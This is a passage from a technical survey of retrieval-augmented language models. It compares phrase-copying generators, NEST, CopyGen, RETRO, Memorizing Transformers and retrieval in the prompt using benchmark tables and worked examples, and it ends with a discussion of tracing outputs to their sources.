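- It must be neither very common nor very rare. Removing the most frequent 1% of phrases, such as "as well as", halves the number of entries in a Wikipedia phrase table.
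- If the phrase occurs in several places, the program picks the occurrence whose context is most similar to the training sentence.

Training then uses the model's own scores to revise the targets. For each opening in the training text, the model retrieves its 128 highest-scoring phrases. If any of them match the words that come next, the highest-scoring match becomes the new target. Otherwise the old target stays. Suppose the opening is "Flag burning" and the rules chose "sends" as the next step. If the model ranks "sends a powerful message", from a passage about a song, among its top 128, that phrase can replace the single word. High-scoring phrases that were wrong serve as hard negatives in the next round.

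This system searches one table of 137 million Wikipedia phrases without first searching for documents. It can produce the same text from different combinations of tokens and phrases, so the text's probability is the sum over all these paths. For example, in "The moon rises", if "The" has a probability of 0.1, "moon" then has 0.05 and "rises" then has 0.1, the token-by-token path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005. If the phrase "The moon" has a probability of 0.01, the path that uses it has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Dynamic programming computes the sum without listing every path.

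The choice of targets made a huge difference to writing. MAUVE was 7.9 with the rules alone, 64.5 after one round of revision and 81.6 after two. The table compares the final system with others on a mixed collection of texts, using openings and continuations of 128 tokens:

| System | MAUVE | Time relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.7 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, trained further | 42.6 | 1.00 |
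| kNN-LM | 13.1 | 6.29 |
| Copy Generator | 52.3 | 4.40 |
| Direct phrase search | 81.6 | 1.29 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise the rise from 42.6 to 81.6, but the lower score comes from a GPT-2 that further training had made worse, largely through formatting problems. The gain over the original GPT-2 is 12 points. Human graders scored 100 cases from 1 to 4 and gave the phrase system 2.70 for coherence and the original GPT-2 2.33, with almost no difference in fluency or grammar. The Copy Generator did worse than GPT-2 in this comparison and often produced similar, meaningless sentences. It was also much slower than in its own paper, because Cao and colleagues included the time taken to collect every phrase from the retrieved documents.

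Phrases also helped with multiple-choice questions, where the system picks the answer with the highest probability. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 23.5% to 36.3%, but was only 23.7% without the phrases. On the other four tests, the gains over the further-trained GPT-2 were between 1 and 5 points. Most of those scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they are weak evidence about whether phrase copying would help a stronger model.

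A later method trains on many divisions of the same sentence. Xue, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Flow of Spans*, point out that a text ABCD can arise as AB then CD, or as ABC then D, and that training on one path biases the model towards it. Their system has nearly the same design as the Copy Generator, but it learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to a reward:

reward = (language model's probability)^α × (score for resembling human writing)^(1 − α)

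A separate network, trained to tell human text from generated text, supplies the second factor. On WikiText-103 with sampling, the model's MAUVE score was 31.7, compared with 26.1 for the Copy Generator and 23.4 for an ordinary transformer. An earlier model that uses the same kind of training but writes token by token reached 29.6, so most of the improvement over the ordinary transformer comes from the training method and only about two points come from copying spans.

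### Changing the collection

Given a store of legal texts but no further training, the Copy Generator scored 28.1 on MAUVE when it continued legal openings with sampling. A GPT-2 trained further on those texts scored 26.9. When both systems always took the most probable choice, the Copy Generator scored lower, at 21.3 against 23.0. Graders preferred the Copy Generator's sampled output to GPT-2's by 52% to 36%, but with 100 openings that gap could be chance.

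Replacing the WikiText-103 store with 3 billion words of Wikipedia also raised the Copy Generator's MAUVE slightly, from 26.1 to 27.0. When Cao and colleagues tripled their phrase table by restoring the phrases their rules had removed, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 39.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but fell from 28.3% to 27.1% on a set of school science questions.

*Kathleen Writes* (2026) describes the opposite result for a small model that inserts corpus phrases among its own words. On a quality score where lower is better, the model scored 1.49 without phrases and 1.17 with phrases from its own 2-million-word training corpus. Larger libraries made the output steadily worse, up to 1.37 with 83 million words. With a library of 2 million words of unfamiliar text, the model scored 1.46, about the same as with no library.

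The model may be too small to use phrases it was not trained on. The Copy Generator, by contrast, started from GPT-2 and trained on 50 times as much text. The paper leaves open whether unfamiliar phrases become useful as models grow.

### Copying with an unmodified model

The systems above all need a specially trained network. *Chunk-Distilled Language Modeling* (Li, Livescu and Zhou, 2025) describes CD-LM, a method that adds copying to an existing model. CD-LM stores short runs of tokens, called chunks, each with a vector for the context before it. It indexes each chunk by the token immediately before it.

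Suppose the model has written "The answer to everything". The program looks only at chunks that followed the token "everything" and compares the vector for "The answer to" with their stored contexts. If the closest context is similar enough, the program pastes its chunk, such as "is 42". Otherwise the model writes one token as usual. The search covers only about 0.002% to 0.011% of the store and needs no extra run of the model, which has already computed the vector.

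Most of the chunks come from a larger model. The larger model reads a text, and the program keeps each run of tokens to which it gave a high probability. In the tests below, GPT-2 small copied chunks chosen by models twelve times its size:

| Test text (perplexity) | GPT-2 small | With kNN-LM | With CD-LM | GPT-2 small, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 22.9 | 25.6 |
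| Medical conversations | 51.7 | 39.7 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Law | 11.4 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Code | 106.4 | 89.9 | 50.8 | – |

The comparison with kNN-LM gives CD-LM two advantages. Its chunks carry some of the larger model's knowledge about which words belong together, and kNN-LM was limited to a store the same size as the chunk store, which keeps only 30% to 40% of the tokens in a full kNN-LM store.

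People can also supply the chunks. When the store held phone numbers and addresses for invented users, GPT-2 XL gave the right details 75.7% of the time, compared with 46.4% when they were in the prompt. With Llama-2-7B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 77.5% and 75.5%.

Finally, a model can generate text faster by copying from its own earlier answers. Doing so cut Llama-2-7B's time per token by 15%. The store held the model's previous answers to the same 80 questions, so the saving would apply mainly to services that repeatedly receive similar requests.

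### NEST: drafting a span and checking it

Once CD-LM accepts a chunk, it copies every token. Li, Chen and colleagues designed NEST to keep only the part of a span that fits (*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, 2024). NEST works with an unmodified language model.

NEST first uses keywords and vectors together to choose 40 passages, each under 200 tokens, based on the question or opening text. The indexes for 33 million Wikipedia passages take up about 12 GB, a tiny fraction of the size of a full token-level store. The language model then produces a key and a value for every token in the 40 passages, creating a temporary datastore of at most 8,000 entries. The passage search also removes misleading neighbours from unrelated passages, but if it misses the right passage, the token search cannot find it either.

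To predict each token, the program finds the 1,024 nearest entries and computes the kNN distribution as usual, with the square root of the key's length as the temperature. The weight on the neighbours depends on how much their distances differ:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp((d_min/d_max − α) / s))

Here d_min and d_max are the squared distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours. For Wikipedia tasks, α is 0.3 and s is 0.1. In the paper, λ is the base model's share, which is one minus this value.

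If the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 20 and the farthest at 100, the ratio is 0.2 and λ is 0.73. If they are at 50 and 100, the ratio is 0.5 and λ is only 0.12. The nearest neighbour therefore gets more weight when it is much closer than the farthest. λ depends only on the ratio, so distances of 200 and 1,000 also give 0.73.

The program then picks the most probable token from the mixture. If λ is at least 0.5 (here, when the ratio is at most 0.3), it also drafts a span. It finds the closest neighbour with that token as its value and takes up to 64 tokens from that point in the passage. If λ is lower, it writes only the one token.

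The model checks the whole draft in a single run, which is much faster than writing the tokens one by one. For each drafted token w, the program computes

a = min(1, p(w) / (γ · p(top)))

where p(w) is the token's probability in the mixture, p(top) is the probability of the most likely token at that position, and γ controls how strict the check is. It keeps the token if a is above 0.5 and otherwise drops it and the rest of the draft.

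Suppose the text so far is "Middlemarch was written by". The mixture favours "George", and the closest matching neighbour is in a passage about another of Eliot's novels: "Silas Marner was written by George Eliot and published in 1861". The draft is then "George Eliot and published in 1861". With γ = 0.05, the value for the 70-billion-weight model, the check might go as follows, treating each year as one token:

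| Drafted token | Its probability | Most likely token | a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot | 0.95 | Eliot (0.95) | 1 | Keep |
| and | 0.20 | comma (0.40) | 1 | Keep |
| published | 0.30 | published (0.30) | 1 | Keep |
| in | 0.70 | in (0.70) | 1 | Keep |
| 1861 | 0.01 | 1871 (0.85) | 0.24 | Reject |

The program drops "1861" and writes "1871" from the mixture. If the model had accepted the whole draft, the program would have used the next stretch of the same passage as a new draft, without another search. The program also blocks each accepted span from being used again, to avoid repetition.

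The check is lenient. At γ = 0.05, a token passes if it is more than one fortieth as likely as the top choice, so "1861" would have passed if the model had given it a probability of 0.03. For the 7-billion-weight model, γ is 0.0005 and the limit is one four-thousandth, so that model would have copied the wrong date in this example. Li and colleagues chose looser settings for smaller models because they worked better in tuning. This is probably because a weak model's rejections are less reliable.

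### How well NEST works

Li and colleagues tested NEST with three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat models. The kNN-LM in the comparison used the same 40 passages but a fixed λ of 0.3 for Wikipedia tasks. Retrieval in the prompt used the top three passages, because more would not fit. The results for the 70-billion-weight model were:

| System | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Word overlap with the real continuation (ROUGE-1) | Questions answered correctly, average of four sets (%) | Factual score for biographies |
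|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 22.9 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| kNN-LM | 7.1 | 26.1 | 44.9 | 36.1 |
| NEST | 6.3 | 32.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| Retrieval in the prompt | 5.3 | 40.5 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| NEST and retrieval in the prompt | 4.8 | 40.2 | 49.8 | 59.2 |

The factual score measures how many statements in a biography the sources support, with a penalty for short answers. NEST did better than kNN-LM on all four measures, but on questions the difference was tiny, and there was none for the two smaller models. Putting retrieved text in the prompt beat NEST on every measure in the table. Combining the two methods helped most with biographies.

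NEST does better than retrieval in the prompt when the retrieved text is misleading. TruthfulQA contains questions about misconceptions, and its score is positive if an answer is closer to a true reference than to a false one. The base model scored 0.14, NEST 0.17 and retrieval in the prompt −0.13. Li and colleagues explain that a model with passages about astrology or myths in its prompt tends to treat them as true, while NEST adjusts only the output.

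NEST was designed partly to avoid the poor writing found in tests of kNN-LM, but the evidence that it does so is mixed. With the 7-billion-weight model on WikiText-103, NEST raised MAUVE from 58.8 to 73.2, but plain kNN-LM reached 82.5.

Li and colleagues also added NEST's parts one at a time to the smallest model, using validation data:

| System | ROUGE-1 on WikiText-103 | Natural Questions (%) | Biographies |
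|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM with passage search | 20.1 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| Adding the varying λ | 24.7 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Adding span drafting | 24.5 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Adding the check | 26.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

More than half of each gain comes from letting λ vary, which doesn't involve copying phrases. Drafting spans made almost no difference to quality until the check could cut them short. Drafting's main benefits are speed and longer runs of text from a single source, which make the output easier to trace.

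With the 70-billion-weight model, NEST generated text 1.8 times as fast as the base model alone. The test ran one request at a time on eight graphics cards, and the base model was not optimised for speed, so the gain over a well-tuned system may be smaller. Lowering γ raised the average drafted span from 5 tokens to 35 and made generation faster still. The factual score was best near γ = 0.05.

A program can use stored text to speed up a model without changing what the model writes. *REST* (2024) describes a system that drafts the next words from a datastore and uses the model to verify them. It made models with 7 and 13 billion weights 1.62 to 2.36 times as fast.

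### Copying exactly from the prompt

Stored text can also reach the model through the prompt, and the model may then have to quote it. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code and random keys from a document in the prompt. The models sometimes changed a character in the middle or failed to stop in the right place.

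Their system, CopyGen, takes its spans from that document and has no datastore. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds small trained networks that make three decisions:

1. **When to copy.** The program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the document. If the run is long enough, a network decides whether to start copying.
2. **How much to propose.** A second network predicts a length, and the program takes that many tokens from the document.
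3. **How much to keep.** The model reads the proposed tokens. For each one, the program subtracts the highest score of any other token from the score of the proposed one. A third network adds a small correction to this margin. The program keeps tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less.

Most correct tokens have large margins, while the margins of mistakes cluster near zero. If the right token has a margin of −0.3, a correction of +0.8 raises it to 0.5 and the copy continues. If the copy has reached the end of the clause and the next token has a margin of 0.4, a correction of −0.9 lowers it to −0.5 and the copy stops. In one of the paper's examples, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" for "IPv", and the correction restored the capital letter.

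The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, produced exactly the right output:

| Material | Base model (%) | With CopyGen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 16.3 | 34.8 |
| Scientific articles | 77.2 | 86.2 |
| Code | 80.4 | 96.5 |
| Random keys | 67.2 | 90.4 |
| Average | 60.3 | 77.0 |

Without the correction to the margins, the average was 60.5%, so nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from that correction. Copying the longest matching text without any check averaged 26.3% over three models, far below the base models' 51.9%, because this method cannot tell where the requested passage ends.

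Training Qwen3-8B further on the task raised its average to 94.7%, far more than CopyGen alone did, and adding CopyGen then brought it to 96.5%. CopyGen's lasting advantage is speed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, it made Qwen3-8B 5.7 times as fast on average. The speedup depends heavily on how much of the output is copied. In the researchers' own setup, speed rose from 56 to 2,483 tokens a second on random keys but only from 56 to 73 on code, where the model also had to write an explanation.

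## What if the network reads the retrieved text instead?

Some designs pass the retrieved text through the network's layers before the network predicts the next token. The text can enter through extra connections inside the network, as in RETRO, through a memory attached to one attention layer, or through the prompt. A kNN-LM uses the neighbours only after the network has made its own prediction, and a phrase-copying generator copies the retrieved phrases into its output.

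### How RETRO uses its neighbours

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, which searches for chunks of 64 tokens instead of single tokens. The value of each datastore entry is the text of two consecutive chunks from a document, and the key is the average of the vectors that BERT computes for the first chunk. The second chunk shows how a passage similar to the current one continued.

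To generate text, the program repeats four steps:

1. It computes a BERT vector for the chunk that has just ended.
2. It finds the entries with the closest keys (two of them during training).
3. A small second network, the encoder, reads each retrieved passage in both directions. It also takes in the main network's vectors for the current chunk, so the same passage gets different vectors in different contexts.
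4. While the main network works on the next 64 tokens, some of its layers read the encoder's vectors through cross-attention.

Ordinary attention draws on earlier tokens of the same text, whereas cross-attention draws on another text. Each retrieved token i has a vector y(i). The layer scores how well y(i) matches the current hidden vector h, turns the scores into weights a(i) with a softmax, and computes

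h′ = h + Σ a(i) · V y(i)

where V is a learned matrix. A kNN-LM uses weights of this kind to divide probability among tokens. RETRO uses them to average vectors, and the layers above can work further on the result. Every third layer does this, starting from the sixth.

The first chunk of a text has no neighbours, because there is no earlier text to search with. For each later chunk, the network reads only the neighbours of the chunk just before it, although ordinary attention passes on what the network took from earlier neighbours.

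BERT's weights stay fixed, so the program can find every neighbour before training begins. REALM, an earlier model that trained its search together with its predictions, had to recompute its stored vectors periodically, which limited the size of its datastore. A search through RETRO's two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds and runs once for every 64 tokens.

### What the datastore added

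Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO in four sizes, from 172 million to 7.5 billion weights, each with a matching transformer without retrieval. The datastore held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing. On most kinds of text in the Pile, a large mixed collection, the largest RETRO model predicted better than Jurassic-1 and Gopher, which have 178 and 280 billion weights. It did no better than its matching transformer on mathematics problems and technical chat logs, where the retrieved neighbours were probably unhelpful.

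They also compared RETRO with their own version of kNN-LM on WikiText-103:

| System | Datastore | Tokens in datastore | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | – | 22.96 |
| kNN-LM | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 19.54 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| RETRO | Web pages (C4) | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| RETRO | Full collection | 1.79 trillion | 3.92 |

With the same stored text, kNN-LM and RETRO performed almost equally well. RETRO's advantage was that its datastore could grow larger because it needed less storage. For Wikipedia, kNN-LM's keys took up 15 TB, while RETRO's whole index took up 215 GB. The full collection took up 93 TB with RETRO and would take up more than 7,000 TB at kNN-LM's rate of 4,096 bytes per token.

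Borgeaud and colleagues also added these connections to a trained transformer. They froze its original weights and trained only the encoder and the cross-attention, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This took 3% as many sequences as the original training, and the model performed nearly as well as a RETRO trained from scratch.

### Copying or combining?

A perplexity of 3.92 is suspiciously low. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles and their near-copies from the training data, but some overlapping text remained. To find out how much this mattered, they retrieved the ten closest neighbours of each chunk of test text and measured the longest run of tokens it shared with any of them. They then recalculated the results using only chunks below a given level of overlap.

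RETRO gained more than the baseline from overlapping text, as expected of a model that can copy. But it still predicted better than the baseline on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that only a modest part of the gain came from leaked test text and that RETRO could generalise from what it retrieved.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disputed the second conclusion. A chunk with little overlap can still contain a few copied words, and the whole gain might come from those. They rebuilt the 425-million-weight RETRO and sorted individual tokens by overlap, which they measured as the length of the longest run of tokens ending with that token that also appeared in a neighbour.

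Retrieval cut the average loss by 11%, with the largest reduction on computer code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%). Nearly all of the reduction came from tokens that appeared in the neighbours. Tokens with an overlap of five had 6% of the loss of tokens with no overlap. Retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens that did not appear in the neighbours.

"Overlap" here is broad enough to include a correct name that the network picked out of a passage with quite different wording, which is useful. The finding about tokens absent from the neighbours is more damaging, because a network that drew new conclusions from the retrieved text should improve on some of them. Norlund and colleagues used a small model and a datastore of 52 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the original size, so larger versions may do better on these tokens. They agree, but do not expect this to change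 the overall picture.

### Larger and instruction-tuned versions

*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) reproduced RETRO with up to 9.5 billion weights and a datastore of 330 billion tokens. Training took about 25% more computation than it does for an ordinary model. At 1.5 billion weights, perplexity was 8.10, compared with 10.18 without retrieval.

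As with kNN-LM, prediction improved much more than task performance. Average accuracy across nine tests rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. RETRO's free writing contained 21% less repetition, but people rated its fluency and coherence almost the same as the ordinary model's. The share of prompts that led to toxic text varied with the datastore. It was 37% for the ordinary model, 40% for RETRO with its training data as the datastore and 35% for RETRO with Wikipedia.

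Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and varied where the retrieved passages entered:

| Where the passages enter | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary model) | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO's encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| Prompt of an ordinary model | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Best passage in RETRO's prompt, the rest in its encoder | 54.1 | 66.7 |

On Natural Questions, an ordinary model with passages in its prompt beat RETRO by ten points. Combining RETRO with passages in the prompt gave the best results, so training with retrieval helped, but moving one passage into the prompt added 13 points by itself.

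A follow-up, *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023), made the encoder look even less necessary. It added RETRO's connections to a model with 43 billion weights that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 48 billion weights, and trained everything on another 100 billion tokens. Across the sizes tried, RETRO matched or beat the perplexity of ordinary models with four times as many weights, and the extra computing time for the largest was under 3%.

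They then trained it to follow instructions, using 128,000 examples of requests and answers. They turned the encoder off during this stage because a search of the training data might have returned irrelevant passages. When they tested the model with relevant passages in its prompt, it scored 38.9% on Natural Questions with the encoder off and 38.6% with it on. A 43-billion-weight model trained on the same text without retrieval scored 37.0%. On eight sets of questions, the advantage over that model averaged 7% without the encoder and 6% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieval made the main network better at using any text in its prompt.

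*Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes a way to use a model's existing cross-attention to choose which stored passages to read. The method trains 64 extra input vectors and 272 weights for combining the attention scores, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### A memory inside an attention layer

*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) applies nearest-neighbour search to attention. In a transformer's attention, every token has a key vector and a value vector. A later token compares its query vector with the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. When a document is too long for the input, the network normally loses the keys and values of the parts that have moved out of it.

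Memorizing Transformers save them. One layer searches the saved keys for those closest to the current query and computes attention over the results. It then mixes this with attention over the text still in the input:

output = g · (attention over memory) + (1 − g) · (attention over current text)

The network learns a separate g for each attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. It learns a number b and sets g = 1/(1 + exp(−b)). If b is 0, the two sources count equally, and if b is −2, the memory gets a share of 0.12. The gate resembles λ in kNN-LM, but it mixes vectors, so later layers can combine the retrieved information with everything else.

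Unlike in TRIME, training does not adjust the saved vectors. This reduces computation enough for the memory to hold up to 262,000 tokens, and predictions kept improving up to that size. In one comparison, a model with a memory matched an ordinary one with five times as many weights. The gains were mostly on rare names and on terms the document had defined earlier, such as functions in code. The program clears the memory at the start of each document, so the memory holds earlier text from the current document, not a permanent corpus.

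### Passages in the prompt

The simplest way to make a network read stored text is to put the retrieved passage in the prompt, because every layer can then attend to it like any other input. If the passage and the text being continued are too long together, the method in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) drops tokens from the beginning of the text being continued.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval-augmented generation the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its weights. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which is often unavailable for commercial models, and it costs more as the data grows. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 58% of the systems that draw on outside evidence retrieve it before generating an answer.

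Putting retrieved text in the prompt also makes it easy to change models. A kNN-LM needs a new datastore for each new network, whereas any model can read ordinary text.

The method depends on the model ignoring bad passages. When Wang and colleagues put RETRO's top neighbour in front of an ordinary model's input, without further training, accuracy dropped to around 24.5%. They suspect that the model paid too much attention to irrelevant text. Instruction tuning probably reduces the problem but does not remove it, since astrology and myth passages misled Llama-2-Chat in the tests of NEST.

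Newer systems also let the model decide, as it works, whether to search, what to search for and how often, rather than retrieving only when the designer specified. Tang and colleagues call this agentic retrieval. The model can then search for a name it found in an earlier passage.

### Joining two facts

Suppose a model has to complete "The number of years between Silas Marner and Middlemarch is". The answer is "ten". The datastore holds two relevant sentences, "Silas Marner was published in 1861" and "Middlemarch was published in 1871", and each year is one token. In a kNN-LM, the neighbours from these sentences have the values "1861" and "1871". If each gets half the weight and the base model gives "ten" a probability of 0.20 and each year 0.01, the mixture is:

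| Token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Mixed, λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1861 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1871 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The search found everything needed to answer the question, but it made the right answer less likely. If a token follows none of the neighbours, its base model probability is multiplied by (1 − λ). Each neighbour adds weight only to its own value. Subtracting one year from the other would require a term that depends on both values, and the formula has none. A larger datastore or a better search would help only if some stored text already stated the answer.

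A network that reads both sentences can combine the two years in one hidden vector, and later layers can compute the difference. RETRO, a Memorizing Transformer and a model with both sentences in its prompt could all do this.

Reading passages in separate prompts does not offer it. *RA-DIT* (2023) describes a system that makes one prompt for each retrieved passage, runs them in parallel and averages the predictions:

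p(w) = Σ share(j) · p(w | passage j, text)

Each passage's share depends on its relevance. Using separate runs gets around the limit on input length, but each run's input contains only one of the two years. A run can still produce "ten" if the model learned the other year in training.

A kNN-LM can also join facts over several steps. If it first writes out two dates, for example, they become part of its input and the base model can subtract one from the other. This works only if the search finds both facts. Geng and colleagues give a question about an actor who appeared in both Stargate SG-1 and Twin Peaks, for which the search found only actors from Stargate SG-1.

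Having the facts in the input does not guarantee that a model will combine them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that require chaining real facts. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" requires two. Models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In one condition, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. In another, models had to recall the facts from their weights, and the researchers used only chains whose individual facts the model knew.

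| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | 94% or more | – |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi, the best model) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 29% (Kimi) | 2–6% |

Models combine two or three facts far better when the facts are in the prompt than when they are stored in the weights. With more facts, accuracy falls quickly even in the prompt. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the models could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Putting retrieved text in the prompt therefore lets a model combine passages, but it can manage only a few steps without writing them out.

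### What each route allows

| Route | Can combine passages in one prediction | Works with a closed model | Typical number of searches | Link from an output token to stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing at the output (kNN-LM) | No | No | One per token | Each neighbour's share of the probability |
| Copying spans (phrase generators, NEST) | No | No | Up to one per token, fewer with long spans | The exact position of a copied span |
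| Cross-attention (RETRO) | Yes | No | One per 64 tokens | Attention weights on retrieved passages |
| Attention memory (Memorizing Transformers) | Yes | No | One per token in each head of one layer | Attention weights on earlier tokens |
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | One per question, or more with an agent | A list of passages the model received |

Passages in the prompt add reading time on top of the searches. Five passages of 200 tokens add 1,000 tokens that every layer has to process. RETRO instead passes its neighbours through a two-layer encoder, but this requires training the connections between the encoder and the main model first. Output mixing needs no training, but its search can take longer than running the base model.

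The methods that combine passages most freely make it hardest to trace the output to any one passage. In the Middlemarch example with λ = 0.25, by contrast, the two neighbours with the value "George" supplied 0.173 of its final probability of 0.248, or 70%, and the base model supplied the rest. Readers can check this split by adding up the numbers.

RETRO has no such sum. Its attention weights measure how much each retrieved token contributed to a vector, but later layers transform that vector and mix it with others, so a high weight does not prove that the passage changed the output. Borgeaud and colleagues point out that a user can still inspect the neighbours or replace them. Running the model again without a passage tests that passage's effect more directly, and this also works for passages in a prompt.

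## Can the output be traced to its sources?

A datastore entry can carry a pointer to its document, so a model that looks up text can name a source for what it writes. Naming a source can mean any of three things:

- Copying: the words of the output came from that text.
- Influence: the text raised the probability of those words.
- Support: the text backs up the statement in the output.

Whether a text supports a sentence is a separate question from whether it influenced the model's output. Suppose a model writes "Middlemarch appeared in 1871". An encyclopedia entry that gives the date supports the sentence even if the model never had access to it. A stored passage about another novel may have raised the probability of "appeared in", but it is not evidence about Middlemarch.

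In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution, and point out that two research fields use the same word, "attribution", for these different things. A law firm that drafts a document with a model might need support to check whether the draft follows local law, and influence to find which documents it borrows from. A common test of support is whether a reader would accept the statement with "According to this source" in front of it.

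The designs differ in what the program can record about copying and influence:

| Design | Copying | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | One token at a time | Yes, by calculation, for the part that comes from the store |
| Span copying (such as NEST) | Yes, for each copied span | Yes, though the model might have written the same words anyway |
| RETRO | No | Only by running the model again without the passage |
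| Passages in the prompt | Only by comparing the texts | Only by running the model again without the passage |

None of them establishes support, because support depends on what the two texts mean. A person or another program has to compare them.

### The retrieved share of a kNN-LM prediction

A token's final probability p in a kNN-LM is the neighbours' part plus the base model's part. Dividing the neighbours' part by the total gives the retrieved share:

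retrieved share = λ · p_kNN / p

For "George" in the Middlemarch example, this is 0.25 × 0.69 / 0.248, the 70% given earlier.

The formula gives the same probabilities as a program that draws each token in two steps. With probability λ, it picks one neighbour at random, favouring close ones, and copies its value. Otherwise it draws a token from the base model. The retrieved share is the probability that a "George" from this program came from a neighbour. The same reasoning divides the share among the neighbours, using their weights of 0.507 and 0.186:

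| Where "George" comes from | Contribution to its probability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closer neighbour | 0.25 × 0.507 = 0.127 | 51% |
| Farther neighbour | 0.25 × 0.186 = 0.047 | 19% |
| Base model | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 | 30% |

We can trace each of the two neighbours to a document, but not the base model's 30%, because it comes from weights shaped by all of the training text.

*SILO Language Models* says that every prediction automatically comes with this kind of attribution, and suggests that data owners could get credit or payment each time their stored text contributes. The retrieved share is not a good measure of influence, although it is an obvious basis for such payments.

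The retrieved share of a token's probability can be positive even when the lookup made the token less likely. If the base model gives a token 0.9 and the neighbours give it 0.5, mixing at λ = 0.25 lowers its probability to 0.8, yet the retrieved share is 16%. To find out whether the lookup made a token more likely, one has to compare the final probability with the base model's. For "George", the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.248.

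The share also overstates the effect of deleting an entry. Deleting the closer "George" entry would lower the token's probability from 0.248 to 0.169, a fall of 32% rather than 51%, because the remaining neighbours would gain weight. The "Mary" entry has no share in the probability of "George", but deleting it would raise that probability to 0.325. The share also depends on λ, which the designer chose. At λ = 0.65, the same neighbours would supply 93% of the probability of "George".

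A more direct way to measure an entry's influence is to delete it and recalculate the score. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a small model with a separate memory. For each byte the model writes, the program erases each stored fact in turn and identifies the one whose removal lowers the byte's score most. In the paper's test, this identified the right fact for every correctly generated byte of a stored value.

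Even the retrieved part of a kNN-LM prediction depends on the trained weights, because the network computes the keys and the query. A different network would lead the system to name other documents. The network's training text therefore influences which documents the system names, but is not named itself. This influence may be small compared with the training text's effect on the base model's own predictions. *SILO Language Models* reports a test that separately replaced the network that computes the vectors and the network that makes the base prediction, using a model trained on more varied text. Replacing the network that makes the base prediction improved perplexity much more.

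A neighbour may contribute a large share of a word's probability without supporting the sentence. In the example from Khandelwal and colleagues about a singer's first operatic role, the stored sentence about Mahler's additions to an opera house's repertoire supplies about 32% of the final probability of "Carmen" at λ = 0.25, but has nothing to do with the singer. In an example from *SILO Language Models*, the model has to continue a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel about a mass breakout from the prison Azkaban. In the closest stored passage, from the fourth novel, a character recalls being sent there without a trial. This passage helps explain why the model predicted the prison's name, but it is not evidence of a breakout.

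### Copied spans

Span copying gives a clearer record, since the program knows the exact position of each copied phrase. Li and colleagues measured how much of NEST's output came from the store when it drafted phrases from retrieved passages and the model checked them:

| Llama-2-Chat model | Questions: tokens from the store | Questions: average span (tokens) | Biographies: tokens from the store | Biographies: average span (tokens) |
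|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 93.4% | 18.4 | 95.5% | 27.9 |
| 13 billion | 52.4% | 4.4 | 53.9% | 10.6 |
| 70 billion | 58.8% | 4.3 | 58.6% | 7.0 |
| 7 billion, passages also in the prompt | 77.5% | 3.1 | 50.3% | 5.1 |
| 13 billion, passages also in the prompt | 33.2% | 3.0 | 48.5% | 5.9 |
| 70 billion, passages also in the prompt | 44.9% | 3.9 | 80.7% | 11.0 |

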